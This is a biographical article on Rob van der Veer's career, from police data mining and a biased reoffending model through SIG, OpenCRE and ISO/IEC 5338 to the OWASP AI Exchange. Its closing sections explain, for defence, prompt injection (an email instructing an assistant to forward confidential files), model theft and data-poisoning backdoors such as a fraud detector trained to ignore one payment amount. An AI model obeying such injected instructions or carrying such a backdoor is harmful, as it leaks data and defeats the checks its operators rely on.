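# Rob van der Veer: his career from early AI work to Software Improvement Group and AI security standards

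## Who he is, and his first twenty years in AI (1992 to about 2012)

Rob van der Veer is a Dutch computer scientist who has worked in artificial intelligence (AI) since 1992 and now helps write AI security standards. He is Chief AI Officer at Software Improvement Group (SIG), an Amsterdam company that assesses the quality and security of other organisations' software. He founded the OWASP AI Exchange, a free guide to attacks on AI systems and defences against them, and led the writing of ISO/IEC 5338, the international standard on the life cycle of AI systems. He is co-editor of prEN 18282, the draft European cybersecurity standard for high-risk AI systems. The certification institute EXIN credits him with 34 years of experience in AI, security and privacy (*Bio*, 2026).

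### How the standards come about

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit whose volunteers publish free, non-binding guidance on software security. Anyone can contribute.

The national standards bodies that belong to ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) send experts to a working group, which drafts a standard. The national bodies then comment and vote on the draft over several rounds, usually for some years, before ISO and IEC publish it. Companies adopt the standard voluntarily or because a customer asks for it in a contract.

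CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts and follow much the same procedure. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes standards to support the EU's 2024 AI Act. An outside organisation such as OWASP can contribute through a liaison, a formal arrangement that carries no national vote.

The Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as an appropriate level of cybersecurity. A harmonised standard turns these requirements into steps that an engineer can take and an auditor can check. Once the European Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may choose not to follow the standard, but it then has to show for itself that it complies.

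### Education and early posts

By his own account, Van der Veer studied computer science, specialising in AI, and started work in 1992 as a programmer and data scientist. He says he has also been a researcher, a hacker and a chief technology officer, and spent about nine years running AI companies as chief executive. This account comes from his interview with the podcast host Sean Martin in Redefining CyberSecurity's *Leaning in on ISO 5338, ISO 27090/27091, and the OWASP AI Exchange*, from about the time ISO/IEC 5338 came out in late 2023. Software produced the transcript, and the publisher warns of errors, so the exact wording may be unreliable.

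His firms did not sell their work as AI. Clients found the term "quite scary", he told Martin, so he and his colleagues spoke of data mining or pattern recognition, as others in the field did. Data mining means finding patterns in large databases and using them to make predictions. A trade article from the time fits his memory. Hoeffnagel (2009), *Politiekorps voorspelt incidenten via datamining*, is a four-page article in the Dutch *Database Magazine* about police forces that predict incidents, and it uses the term data mining but never artificial intelligence. The software came from Sentient, an Amsterdam company. Sentient's current sales page, *Crime Analysis*, lists almost the same police uses that van der Veer described to Hoeffnagel, now under the heading "A.I. in Security & Compliance".

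Hoeffnagel's article, which names van der Veer as director of Sentient in May 2009, is also the best evidence of where he worked in these years. Later biographies are vaguer. OWASP's *Rob van der Veer*, the speaker biography for a 2024 conference in Lisbon, describes him as an engineer, researcher and CEO in AI businesses since 1992, but names no employer before SIG. *The AI Conundrum* (2024), a podcast episode, refers to "AI startups in the 90s" without naming them.

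It is unclear whether he spent the whole period at Sentient, because no employer is named for the years from 1992 to the early 2000s and he spoke to Martin of companies in the plural. Sentient's history goes back far enough. According to its *About Us* page, the AI researcher Marten den Uyl started a firm named Sentient Machine Research in 1990 and later built three companies out of it. The same page says Sentient was founded in 2003 but has helped clients since 2001, the year Sentient elsewhere gives for its entry in the Dutch trade register. None of this material mentions van der Veer. He was chief executive for nine years and joined SIG in about 2012, so if those years were unbroken and ended with that move, they began in about 2003, one of the two founding dates.

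According to the speaker notes for van der Veer's talk *OpenCRE and the art of performing SAMM assessments*, his involvement with security goes back to "hacking into the British RAF in 1986", six years before his first job in AI. RAF presumably means the Royal Air Force. The notes do not explain what he entered, how, or whether anyone noticed, and speakers commonly supply such biographies themselves. The notes also credit him with building AI for national security, but give no client or date.

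### DataDetective

Sentient's package DataDetective let people without statistical training search a database, find groups in it and make predictions from it. It read directly from common database systems and could export its results to a spreadsheet or the mapping program MapInfo.

Most of its functions relied on fuzzy matching. An ordinary database query returns only records that meet a condition exactly, while fuzzy matching measures how closely records resemble each other across many features, so it can also find near matches. Van der Veer described it to Hoeffnagel as a kind of associative memory. People make sense of a new situation by asking what it resembles. No two crimes are identical, but two may share details that point to the same offender. The method suited police files, which are rarely tidy, because it could handle wrong and missing entries, process free text, and work with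 relatively little data preparation.

An analyst searched by filling in one column of requirements and another of wishes. The program returned the records that met every requirement and came closest to the wishes. For example, an analyst might require burglaries in one district since January and prefer those with a forced back door, a weekday afternoon time and stolen jewellery. A burglary that matched except for taking place in the evening would remain a candidate, whereas a strict query on all five conditions would have excluded it.

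A function named Looking Glass searched for groups that nobody had defined in advance. It drew each record as a dot and gradually moved similar dots together. A record with forty features is a point in forty-dimensional space, which no screen can show. Sentient's own algorithm searched for clusters in the full space, then projected them onto two dimensions as faithfully as it could. The analyst could zoom in on a cluster, colour the dots by one feature, or see a profile of what the cluster's members had in common.

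Analysts used decision trees for a different purpose, to explain why records belong to a known group. The program looks for features that separate members from non-members, splits the records by those features, and repeats the process within each part. The resulting branches show which features matter, and analysts can follow them to make a prediction about a new case. The Dutch police also made forecast maps, which plotted types of crime by date, time and other factors such as the weather.

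Some uses concerned people more than places. Van der Veer told Hoeffnagel that the police compared a case with past incidents to pick out possible suspects, and mapped criminal networks. Sentient's sales page also describes models that learn to recognise people who are "probably armed and dangerous".

### Why the police bought it, and whether it worked

Hoeffnagel's main source was Mick Hoff, who had served 28 years in the Amsterdam police and by 2009 led the data-mining project of a southern force, Midden en West Brabant. While in Amsterdam, Hoff and his colleagues had compared the available tools and found three with similar capabilities: SPSS Clementine, SAS Enterprise and DataDetective. Hoff thought the SPSS and SAS packages better suited to specialists, and the force wanted its own officers to run the analyses without being overwhelmed by the technology. DataDetective was also easy to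 extend with custom work. The choice therefore depended on who would use the software, and Hoff did not argue that Sentient's predictions were more accurate.

His example of daily use was New Year's Eve, a night of fires, fights and fireworks in many Dutch towns. Months ahead, analysts studied where earlier trouble had occurred, what kind it was and who took part. They adjusted for changes, such as a troublemaker from the previous year who was now in prison. By December they had turned the analysis into a plan for how many officers to send where and when. Hoff called data mining a generator of hypotheses, and a police analyst still wrote the document.

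When asked whether the software worked, Hoff immediately said yes. He said that information that used to take three weeks now took at most two days, and that eight in ten reports held what the police needed at that moment. He also cited the force's own research, which found that data reached the work floor up to twenty times faster, although going from three weeks to two days is a factor of about ten. He said the chance of catching offenders had gone up, but gave no figure. These are the estimates of a user who described his own job as largely that of a "technology evangelist", and Sentient prints his praise among its customer testimonials. The article includes no comparison with a force that worked without the software. The time saving is still believable, since a force can easily notice it. The rise in arrests would need a comparison, because arrest rates change for many other reasons.

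Researchers at the Dutch Police Academy later made that kind of comparison for another system, the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which the Amsterdam police's own data-mining team developed. According to its designer's 2014 slides (Willems, in *CAS*), CAS divided the city into squares of 125 by 125 metres and described each by its crime history, its residents and businesses, and its distance from known offenders. A neural network then used this data to score the risk of a crime in each square in the next two weeks.

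Mali, Bronkhorst-Giesen and den Hengst (2017), in *Predictive policing*, followed four police teams that tried CAS between September 2015 and February 2016, and compared burglary numbers with the same months a year earlier. Monthly burglaries fell by an average of 8.9 per cent in Enschede, 7.8 per cent in Groningen-Noord and 5.2 per cent in Hoorn, and rose by 8.6 per cent in Hoefkade. Nationally, they fell by 13.9 per cent. The researchers found no sign that CAS had reduced burglary, but warned that their study design could not prove an effect either way.

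The predictions had some value. In earlier Amsterdam data, the riskiest 3 per cent of squares contained 13.5 per cent of burglaries, 4.5 times what chance would give. Mali and colleagues attributed much of the gap to how the teams used the forecasts, since they mostly responded with extra patrols and seldom asked why a square was at risk. They also found much enthusiasm for the system among the police, which their measurements did not support. The study was not fully independent, because Reinder Doeleman of the Amsterdam police had commissioned it, but its result was not favourable to the force that built CAS. The study cannot settle whether DataDetective worked, but it gives a reason to treat Hoff's figures as evidence about the speed of reports and to leave open the question of the effect on crime.

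### The reoffending model

Van der Veer himself later raised a different doubt about his police work. In the Redefining CyberSecurity interview, he described a project to reduce crime by giving offenders, including juveniles, attention based on their profiles. The model predicted whether a person would reoffend. Its inputs included how often they had offended before, and the profile also covered age and types of offence. Ethnicity was not an input.

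The predictions were still biased by ethnicity. Van der Veer said that some ethnic groups had higher offence frequencies for reasons to do with society and neighbourhood, so frequency worked as a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a forbidden one. Police files also count only the offences that officers record, so if officers watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents collect longer records for the same behaviour.

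In an example with invented numbers, a rule is applied to 100 young people with a police record from each of two ethnic groups, and it flags anyone with three or more offences in the past year.

| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and offend again | 10 | 20 |
| Flagged, and do not offend again | 10 | 20 |
| Not flagged, and offend again | 8 | 6 |
| Not flagged, and do not offend again | 72 | 54 |
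| Share flagged among those who do not offend again | 10 of 82 (12%) | 20 of 74 (27%) |

The rule doesn't use ethnicity, yet it flags 20 people in group A and 40 in group B. A defender of the rule can reply that a flag is equally reliable in both groups, since half of those flagged in each do offend again. But a young person who won't offend again has a 12 per cent chance of being flagged in group A and a 27 per cent chance in group B. An auditor will miss this difference by checking only the list of inputs, without counting the outcomes for each group.

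By Van der Veer's account, privacy officers and lawyers examined the project carefully and thought it a fair balance between public safety and the rights of the offender. The team knew of "some bias" but accepted it because it was indirect and because, without the model, the police would have had to hold everyone at the station equally long and could not have given the right attention to the right people. Today, he said, he would analyse the model's performance, find far too much ethnic bias, and reject the model. He calls this a moral change. In his view, the underlying principles stay the same over time, but the balance a society strikes between equal treatment and safety shifts.

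The weak point of his earlier defence is the word "indirect", because it makes little difference to the person the police single out whether ethnicity entered the calculation directly or through a count of offences. The argument about detention is harder to dismiss, since dropping the model would also harm people if everybody then stayed longer in a cell. Weighing the two arguments would require figures on error rates and hours in custody, which van der Veer did not give. He also did not name the police force or the software, so the model may not have been DataDetective.

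His date for the work, "back in the nineties", is also doubtful. Willems's 2014 slides describe "over 12 years" of investment in data mining by the Amsterdam force, which points to a start in about 2002 or a little earlier. Hoff told Hoeffnagel that around 2004 the force saw the promise of prediction from historical data and was also looking into predictions about repeat offenders. *Wat is er nieuw aan het voorspellen van criminaliteit?* (Rienks and Schuilenburg, 2020), a history of crime prediction in the Netherlands, says that the police first studied hotspot maps in the mid-1990s and that the techniques of predictive policing first appeared in a national police strategy of 2006.

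Rienks and Schuilenburg also write that the Dutch police predict where crimes will happen, while the Chicago police predict who will offend. That is true of CAS, but Hoff's remark about repeat offenders shows that Amsterdam had at least considered predicting people. Others had considered it too. Van der Zanden's master's thesis, *Geweld(ig): datamining!* (2005), which had two supervisors from the police in the Hague area, used data mining to look for the profile of violent offenders. The kind of project that van der Veer remembers is therefore plausible, and it fits the early 2000s better than the 1990s. A smaller project in the 1990s, perhaps with another force, is also possible.

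### What he concluded about regulation

Van der Veer told the story to answer a question he often hears at work, whether AI regulation will stifle innovation. In his answer, he distinguishes between paperwork and prohibition. Rules require a company to assess the risks of its system, and he considers this effort fairly small and useful to the company because it prevents incidents that would hurt the business. He cited recent research to support his claim that the effort is small, but did not name it.

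He said that prohibition does stop some innovation, and that it should. People apply a new technology to everything and only later recognise that some uses were wrong. He compared this with the enthusiasm for linking databases of personal information, which cooled once the harm to individuals became clear and privacy law followed. In a short LinkedIn post on the subject, he had likened such uses to smoking on an aeroplane. He told Martin that some of the replies were quite negative.

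His own case partly supports his argument. Lawyers and privacy officers reviewed and approved the model at the time, so careful review within a project does not always prevent a use that people later regret. A critic could answer that legislators share the blind spots of their period, and that banning a use too early may stop applications that would have turned out well.

He also described the law a little too broadly, listing police profiling that predicts behaviour from a person's characteristics among the uses that the AI Act forbids. The Act bans predicting that someone will commit a crime only when the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. It exempts tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a criminal activity. Police systems that assess the risk of reoffending on a wider basis count as high-risk, so they are lawful under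 strict conditions. A model built on the number of past offences could be banned or allowed, depending on what else went into the assessment and how much of it an officer made.

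## Software Improvement Group: from building software to assessing it (about 2012 to 2022)

After about twenty years of building software, van der Veer joined Software Improvement Group, which assesses other organisations' software. He told Martin in the Redefining CyberSecurity interview that he "had made so many mistakes" in his career and wanted to help other organisations avoid them.

He said in the interview that the move happened "12 years ago". The interview appeared after the political deal on the AI Act in December 2023 and no later than April 2024, so, taken literally, he moved between December 2011 and April 2012. He may have rounded the number, but there is independent evidence that he was at SIG by January 2014, when Computable's *CIP, SIG en UWV verbeteren softwarerecept* (2014) reported on a security method he had helped to start. SIG's part in that work began in early 2013.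 He therefore most likely moved in 2012, or possibly in late 2011.

### What SIG does

SIG began in 2000 as a spin-off of the University of Amsterdam. Clients hand over their source code, and SIG's tools measure it against ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard that divides software quality into characteristics such as maintainability, reliability and security. The code receives a rating from one to five stars. SIG's consultants also review code by hand and advise on repairs, according to the page *Software Improvement Group* from Security Delta, a Dutch network of security organisations.

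Maintainability is how easily and safely somebody can change the code later. A program can work perfectly and still score badly. Suppose a programmer has pasted the same discount rule into nine places in a web shop. The shop charges the right prices today, but when the discount changes, someone has to update all nine copies, and if they miss one, the shop may charge the wrong price.

The stars are relative to SIG's benchmark, its collection of analysed code. Three stars means average for that collection, so a three-star system may still be poor. *National Cyber Security Centre updates its security guidelines*, a 2024 press release from Software Improvement Group, put the benchmark at over 200 billion lines from more than 18,000 systems. By 2026 it had grown to over 400 billion lines and 30,000 systems, according to News in the Channel's *Software Improvement Group releases State of Software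 2026 Report*.

While van der Veer worked there, SIG developed its own platform, Sigrid. By his account, the company is now mainly a software vendor that also offers advice.

### His practices and titles

Van der Veer set up SIG's consulting practice for security and privacy, and another for AI. OWASP's biography of him for a 2020 user day listed him as a principal consultant who had established and still led the security and privacy practice, but did not mention an AI practice. The speaker notes for his 2023 talk on OpenCRE gave the same job title and included AI in the list of practices. He probably started the AI practice between the two dates, although the short 2020 biography may have omitted it.

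The software company Micro Focus described him as director of security, privacy and AI in an undated biography. He probably held that title between the 2023 talk and March 2024. By 29 March 2024 he was signing as senior director. SIG called him "Senior Principal Expert" in a press release of 2 September 2024, but OWASP listed him as senior director at its San Francisco conference that year.

He became Chief AI Officer between then and 2 September 2025, when SIG updated an article that uses the new title. The article uses it when describing a keynote he gave in 2024, but SIG most likely applied his later title to the earlier event. Most pages that still call him senior director are old conference biographies. Infosecurity Magazine's profile, from about 2026, gives his current title.

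### Agreeing on security before the software exists

In its security assessments, SIG kept finding elementary mistakes, and many systems scored two stars. SIG's *Grip on Secure Software* attributes this to vague agreements and poor checking. Clients assumed that an expert supplier would build in security without being asked, while suppliers waited for clients to specify it. When time ran short, suppliers worked on the features in the contract.

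The paper's unnamed author, evidently van der Veer, took the problem in early 2013 to CIP, a centre through which Dutch government bodies share knowledge of information security and privacy. A working group then wrote a guide, *Grip on Secure Software Development*. Marcel Koers, then head of information security at the benefits agency UWV, did most of the writing. Computable credits both Koers and van der Veer with starting the method. *Grip op Secure Software Development (SSD)* (Koers, Paans and colleagues, 2015), the second version, lists van der Veer as one of five authors.

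The guide lets a client steer the result without interfering in how the supplier works. The client first analyses what could go wrong, then picks from a standard list the requirements that the system needs. Once the supplier accepts them, the client knows what to expect, and the supplier knows that further demands must go through a formal change procedure. Reviewers read the source code during or after the build, and testers check the delivered software against the same requirements. The client then formally accepts whatever risks remain. At launch and during use, penetration testers try to break in as an attacker would.

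Many clients had relied on penetration testing alone, usually just before release. The supplier would patch the holes that the testers happened to find, but had no time left to repair the design. Other clients required in the contract that the software meet the OWASP Top 10, a well-known list of common weaknesses. One item was leaking sensitive data, but it gives no measure of when a supplier has done enough to prevent leaks, so the two sides can't use it to settle a dispute.

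AppSec Europe's *Grip on SSD*, the summary of a 2016 conference talk, reports more than 20 participating organisations, including the Dutch tax office and IBM. TenderNed, the Dutch government's procurement site, hosts a copy of the 2015 guide, so at least one public buyer probably attached it to a tender. This is decent evidence that people used the method. It does not show that their software became safer, and SIG's paper gives no star ratings from before and after they used it. SIG also had a commercial interest in the method, because it sells code review, one of the prescribed checks.

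Van der Veer stayed with the project and spent six months as co-author of the third version of the requirements. *Grip on Secure Software Development requirements* (van der Veer, 2024) describes the earlier document as a "randomly-ordered checklist". The new version groups the requirements by SIG's security model.

### Making security fit into a sprint

His next guideline came about while he was working on a CIP guide to security in Agile development, in which teams deliver software in short rounds called sprints. He noticed that the draft was unintentionally repeating OWASP's Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM), a framework for building up a secure development process step by step. According to his speaking notes, OWASP SAMM's *Agile Guidance for SAMM*, he persuaded the government side to refer to SAMM and offered the SAMM group the missing Agile advice, which would also go into the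 Dutch guide. He began in April 2018.

A team that delivers every few weeks can't send each version to a security department and wait for the findings, and its developers can't keep hundreds of requirements in mind. In *SAMM Agile Guidance*, Van der Veer therefore advises teams to sort their security requirements before development starts. The team sets aside those that don't apply, that concern risks the organisation accepts, or that a good software framework already takes care of. Of the remaining requirements, those that always apply go into the team's Definition of Done, its checklist for finished work. The rest go onto a pick list, each with a trigger. For example, a task that involves storing passwords triggers the rules on hashing, which turns a password into a code that is hard to reverse.

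In his talk, he compared this to washing your hands before dinner, a habit that saves you from analysing the danger each time. Teams should still do threat modelling, working out how an attacker might harm the system, but developers find it hard to think like attackers and will miss things. The guidance is based on interviews, publications and observation of many organisations, and includes no figures on results. He closed by advising the audience to turn a security programme into one for overall software quality, which is also how SIG sells its work.

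### From too many standards to OpenCRE

The overlap between CIP and SAMM was a small example of a general problem. In November 2019 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published *Advancing Software Security in the EU* by van der Veer, Valkema and colleagues. They found that the requirements in software security standards largely overlap and that the bodies writing them often work without proper coordination. Buyers gain little from having so many standards. For example, someone without security expertise can evaluate only 22 of the 286 controls in OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS).

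Among other things, the report proposed a common repository of security measures, with references to the standards that cover each one. Van der Veer went on to build a similar catalogue, OpenCRE, with Spyros Gasteratos, another software security specialist. The project was under way by 2020. *Improving OpenCRE* (Klein Breteler, 2022) cites the ENISA recommendation as support for the project, but van der Veer helped to write the report, so the recommendation isn't an independent endorsement.

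Earlier attempts had mapped standards directly onto each other, which soon becomes unmanageable. Forty standards form 780 pairs, and a new edition of one standard affects 39 of those pairs. OpenCRE instead links each standard to shared topics, called Common Requirements, so forty standards need only forty sets of links.

OWASP SAMM gives an example. A reader of its page on threat assessment follows a link to the OpenCRE topic "Threat modeling processes". There the reader finds the passages on the same subject in other documents:

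| Document | Publisher | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) | NIST, the US standards institute | PW1.1 |
| ISO 27000 series on information security | ISO and IEC | A.14.2.5 |
| PCI DSS | The payment card industry | 6.5.5 |
| ASVS | OWASP | V1.4 |

Often no exact counterpart exists. For example, SAMM has a section on architecture design, but the SSDF has no direct equivalent. OpenCRE links the section to a broad topic on design processes, which leads to narrower and related topics. One of these is threat modelling, which links to PW1.1 again. Because its topics form a hierarchy, OpenCRE can include both broad and very detailed documents without treating their sections as equivalent.

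Links also break when standards change. To prevent this, the makers of a standard were to put OpenCRE numbers in their own text, which the software scans regularly. If a passage moves in a new edition, its number moves with it. In June 2022 this did not yet work because the makers still had to add the numbers. Klein Breteler, a Radboud University student whom van der Veer supervised at SIG, also found the topic pages confusing because the hierarchy was upside down and a single page could list as many as ten entries from the same standard.

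SAMM now links every part of its model to OpenCRE, and in September 2024 the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre made OpenCRE the main way its web application guidelines refer to other standards. Koen Sandbrink of the centre said that an organisation that already complies with another standard need not take the same measure twice. This holds only when the two measures are the same, so somebody still has to compare the passages OpenCRE finds. For example, if one standard requires idle sessions to end after fifteen minutes and another after thirty, both belong under the topic of session time-out, but a system that waits thirty minutes meets only the second.

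SIG contributed the security model that gives the catalogue its framework, and uses OpenCRE in Sigrid. Anyone can consult the content for free. Poll, a Radboud University lecturer, presents it to students as a way to navigate many similar guidelines and names van der Veer as one of its makers, though Poll was also Klein Breteler's first supervisor and so knew the project closely.

### AI as software

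As more of SIG's clients built AI systems, van der Veer saw familiar faults recur. He told Martin about engineers whose video recognition system was supposed to use blurred images to keep people anonymous. It performed poorly on part of the task, so the engineers went back to the original images. They meant no harm, but this removed the privacy protection that the project had promised.

He attributes such decisions to the fact that data scientists, who build the models, are typically told, "get me a working model". They work apart from the other programmers, under different rules, and copy and paste code until an experiment succeeds. When the model goes into production, another team takes it over and can't tell why the code looks as it does or which approaches have already failed, because nobody wrote that down. Van der Veer blames training and management more than the data scientists.

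SIG has measured part of this. *AI assurance* (van der Veer and Oualmakran, 2024) reports that 73 per cent of AI and big-data systems in SIG's 2023 benchmark scored below average for maintainability. Test code, which programmers write to check that other code works, made up 2 per cent of the code in a typical one of these systems, compared with 43 per cent in the benchmark. *How to avoid an AI crisis* (Software Improvement Group, 2024), the September 2025 update of the same article, again gives 73 per cent, now from the 2025 report, and puts test code at 1.5 per cent.

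Data scientists usually test their models only by measuring the accuracy of the whole system. Van der Veer and Oualmakran show the weakness of this with a model that predicts drink sales from weather reports. A fault makes the temperature always read zero, which lowers the model's accuracy from 95 per cent to 80, a score that still looks respectable. A small test of the function that reads the temperature would expose the fault at once.

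The gap in test code is hard to explain away because it is so wide, but the figures have limits. Neither article gives the number of AI systems in the sample. SIG selected them by their documentation and by technologies such as R, a programming language for statistics. Van der Veer and Oualmakran describe R as a tool designed for experiments, so the selection may favour code that looks like laboratory work. Both articles also end by offering SIG's services for the problem they describe. That is no reason to dismiss the results, since some AI systems in the sample scored well, but an outside researcher can't check the measurements without the underlying data.

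These figures cover the code of AI systems, whether people or AI wrote it. SIG addressed AI-written code separately in *State of Software 2026* (2026), which found that such code made up 1.9 per cent of enterprise code in production and had twice as many security risk violations as human-written code.

Van der Veer's remedy is to treat AI as software with some peculiarities, an idea that also underlies ISO/IEC 5338. An organisation that already has version control, testing, documentation and security checks should extend them to its AI teams with small adaptations. He would put data scientists and software engineers in the same team so that they learn from each other, and measure the code continuously so that the team sees the effect of its habits. As in the Agile guidance, he wants shared platforms to handle as many requirements as possible, because engineers can't keep them all in mind.

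He concedes that this slows data scientists down, since they have to document their experiments. One could argue that the discipline should start only once a model has proved its worth, because most experiments fail and polishing their code is a waste. Van der Veer answers that this is too late, because the team will have lost the knowledge of what it tried. He also expects the benefit to come quickly, with maintainable code written in the morning already helping its author in the afternoon. His argument is stronger for records of experiments, which nobody can reliably reconstruct afterwards, than for tests and tidy structure, which a team can still add before release if its managers allow the time.

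## ISO/IEC 5338 and the OWASP AI Exchange (2022 to 2025)

Van der Veer had already written security guidance for CIP, OWASP and ENISA when he turned to standards for AI. In the Redefining CyberSecurity interview, he described this work as "thought leadership", a way for SIG to share what it learns from research and clients. It is unclear when he joined the group that wrote ISO/IEC 5338, but he was leading it by February 2023, when The Application Security Podcast interviewed him.

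ISO and IEC do not name individual authors, and the foreword of the published standard (ISO/IEC, 2023) credits only SC 42, their joint subcommittee on AI. The claim that van der Veer was lead author comes from him, from SIG, and from biographies that one of them probably supplied. It is still credible, because he made it publicly while the other members of the group were working on the standard and could have objected. National bodies voted on the final draft between 11 September and 6 November 2023, according to the ISO/IEC (2023) notice, and the ISO/IEC catalogue gives 20 December as the publication date.

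### What ISO/IEC 5338 keeps, changes and adds

The standard builds on ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, which describes the life cycle of software, and on ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, which does the same for systems in general. Both divide the work into processes, such as defining requirements, managing risks, testing and disposal. ISO/IEC 5338 has 33 processes, and 30 of them come from the older standards.

Some of the 30 processes are unchanged, probably including design definition and system analysis, since they share a single page with two other processes. Others gain a list of points that matter for AI. In *ISO 5338 AI systems standard* (2024), van der Veer writes that project managers need to know how unpredictable the experimental stage can be, and that risk management has to cover new subjects such as unwanted bias. In his slides for the International Telecommunication Union, *(Gen)AI security & privacy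 controls* (2024), he adds a warning for the start of a project that regulations may forbid the application. He also writes that every process comes with such points, but the final draft from ISO/IEC (2023) states this only for the processes that it modifies.

The three new processes are knowledge acquisition, AI data engineering and continuous validation. Knowledge acquisition means collecting what experts know and putting it into a form a rule-based system can use. AI data engineering covers gathering, labelling and preparing data.

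Training a model is not on the list, although many people would call it the most distinctive activity in AI. Because he sees AI as software, Van der Veer argues that training fits perfectly into the existing implementation process, in which programmers write the code. A separate process for training would have made it easier for data scientists to keep working apart from everyone else.

Continuous validation is easiest to follow in an example. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will miss an appointment, so that staff can phone them beforehand. The hospital accepted the model because, in a trial without phone calls, 60 per cent of the patients it flagged did stay away. Two kinds of change can spoil it later:

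- The hospital takes over a clinic whose patients are much older. The model now receives data unlike the data it learned from, which is called data drift. The team can notice this at once by comparing new records with old ones.
- The hospital starts to send text reminders, and patients who used to forget now turn up. The input looks the same but the right answer has changed, which is called concept drift. The team can notice this only after the appointments, by comparing predictions with attendance.

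If the share falls to 45 per cent, the team retrains the model on recent records and validates it again. Ordinary software also goes out of date, but the team can measure a model's decline. However, a flagged patient who comes because of a phone call looks like a wrong prediction, so the staff would have to leave a few, chosen at random, without a call to measure the model's accuracy.

The standard describes how teams can organise such work, but companies get certified against ISO/IEC 42001, which covers managing AI across a whole organisation. A company can therefore follow ISO/IEC 5338 without any public record of it, so it is hard to judge how widely the standard is used. SIG uses ISO/IEC 5338 in its own assessments and coaching.

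### From privacy guide to AI Exchange

Meanwhile, van der Veer was building a free guide, then called the AI Security and Privacy Guide, which became the OWASP AI Exchange. The Exchange's *AI Security Overview* says that he founded the project in 2022 and that it started "on October 22". The phrase refers to October 2022, since a 2025 OWASP copy of the text has "in October 22" and his slides also date the project to the last quarter of that year. He presented the guide under its original name on The Application Security Podcast on 23 February 2023, according to the Exchange's list of talks.

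The project began in 2022 and took the name AI Exchange in the autumn of 2023. In an early version, OWASP urgently asked experts to help before mid-December with input for the AI Act's security standard, and credited van der Veer with 31 years of experience, which also points to 2023. The Exchange was at first a shared working document whose content would periodically go into the guide. As late as July 2024, van der Veer signed a message to OWASP's board with "AI security and privacy guide - including the AI Exchange". In March 2025 OWASP made the Exchange a flagship project, the status it gives to its most important work.

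SIG donated the Exchange's first framework of threats and controls, according to the project's page *Connect with us*. SIG's undated press release *Advancing AI Security Together* likewise says that the Exchange uses SIG's threat model. The threat model maps how training data flows into an AI model, which sits inside an application with an input and an output. Each threat appears where the attack happens, with a letter for what it damages, such as the secrecy of the training data or the behaviour of the AI model. SIG has also gained from the donation, because EXIN, which it acquired in 2021, now offers a certificate in AI security that builds on the Exchange, with course material by van der Veer.

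### How the guide sorts attacks

The Exchange distinguishes threats during development, threats through use of the model, and other threats to the running system, because the defence depends on where the attack takes place. For example, in each case of model theft below, the thief ends up with the model or a close copy, but a control that stops one theft may do nothing against the others.

| Place of the attack | What the thief does | Main controls |
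|---|---|---|
| Development | Copies the model from a data scientist's files | Restricted access, separate storage for sensitive files |
| Use of the model | Sends many questions and trains a new model on the answers | Limits on the number of questions, monitoring |
| Running system | Breaks into the network and copies the model from the live system | Protection of the stored model, making its contents hard to read |

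General controls apply to all three places: governing the use of AI, keeping as little sensitive data as possible, and limiting the harm a misbehaving model can do. The last has become more important as models have begun to act on their own. An assistant that reads email might receive a message with hidden instructions to forward confidential files, an attack known as prompt injection. The Exchange advises assuming that some of these attacks will get past the filters. It borrows programmer Simon Willison's rule that such a leak requires three things: text from the attacker, access to sensitive data, and a way to send data out. A company that can't keep hostile messages out can still prevent the leak by removing either of the other two.

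The guide covers only what is specific to AI, such as training data and models, and refers readers to other sources for protecting things like a customer database. A company first selects the threats that apply to its system and works out whether it or a supplier must deal with each. It then chooses controls, checks what its suppliers have done, and decides whether it can accept the remaining risk.

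### Data poisoning, from attack to remaining risk

The OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* describes data poisoning as manipulating the data a model learns from. An attacker may break into the training database, tamper with data at a supplier, or open fake accounts whose product reviews later become training data. Poisoning meant as sabotage makes the model fail on ordinary input, so ordinary tests tend to expose it. Targeted poisoning, also called a backdoor, affects only input that contains a trigger.

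One of the guide's examples is a fraud detector that has learned to ignore transactions of one particular amount, say €4,137.20. The bank's test data may not include a payment of that amount, so the model scores as well as before. Reading the model doesn't help either, because its numbers make no sense to a human reviewer.

The bank's first defence is to keep attackers away from the data. It restricts access, logs changes, and stores a hash of each record, a short code that no longer matches if someone alters the record. But the hashes will still match if the records were poisoned before they reached the bank, so the bank also needs to know where its data came from.

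Next, the bank can search the data for records that look unlike the rest. It might discard the strangest ones and have someone investigate the doubtful ones. A strict threshold also throws out rare but genuine payments, which makes the model worse, and a careful attacker will make the poisoned records look normal.

The bank can split the training data at random among several models and compare their answers. If there are few poisoned records, most of the models will have seen little of the trigger, and the bank can ignore the one that disagrees. The more poisoned records there are, the less this helps. The bank can also add noise to the data to blur the trigger, but that is useless against an attacker who can access the data after the noise is added.

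Some repair is possible even after training. In a technique called selective amnesia, engineers first retrain the model on clean data with random labels, so that it forgets both its intended task and the backdoor. They then reteach the task with a small set of correct examples. According to the guide, about 0.1 per cent of the original data can be enough, and the engineers don't need to know the trigger.

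None of this gives certainty, because testers can only try the kinds of poisoning they think of. The bank should therefore also limit the damage a wrong answer can do, for example by having an employee check large payments regardless of the model's output. Someone at the bank then has to accept the remaining risk.

Much of this work lies outside the usual skills of a security department. By van der Veer's count, about half of the controls against attacks on machine learning fall to data scientists. His February 2024 slides are consistent with this, listing 18 technical controls for IT security staff and 17 for data scientists. Including controls for governance, data limitation and limits on the model's behaviour lowers the data scientists' share to 17 of 51, or a third. These counts don't measure how much work each control takes or how well it protects. The division matters most to organisations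 that train their own models. Those that buy a ready-made model leave most of the data science to the supplier, and according to the Exchange, most of their own controls will be familiar security measures.

### Text without copyright

Van der Veer told Martin that the Exchange grew out of his work on the AI Act. AI security changes quickly and draws on many disciplines, and no single European committee can include all the experts it needs. An open project can consult them, but its text helps a committee only if the committee is allowed to use it. The Exchange therefore carries a CC0 mark, which lets anyone copy, change or sell the text without permission or attribution.

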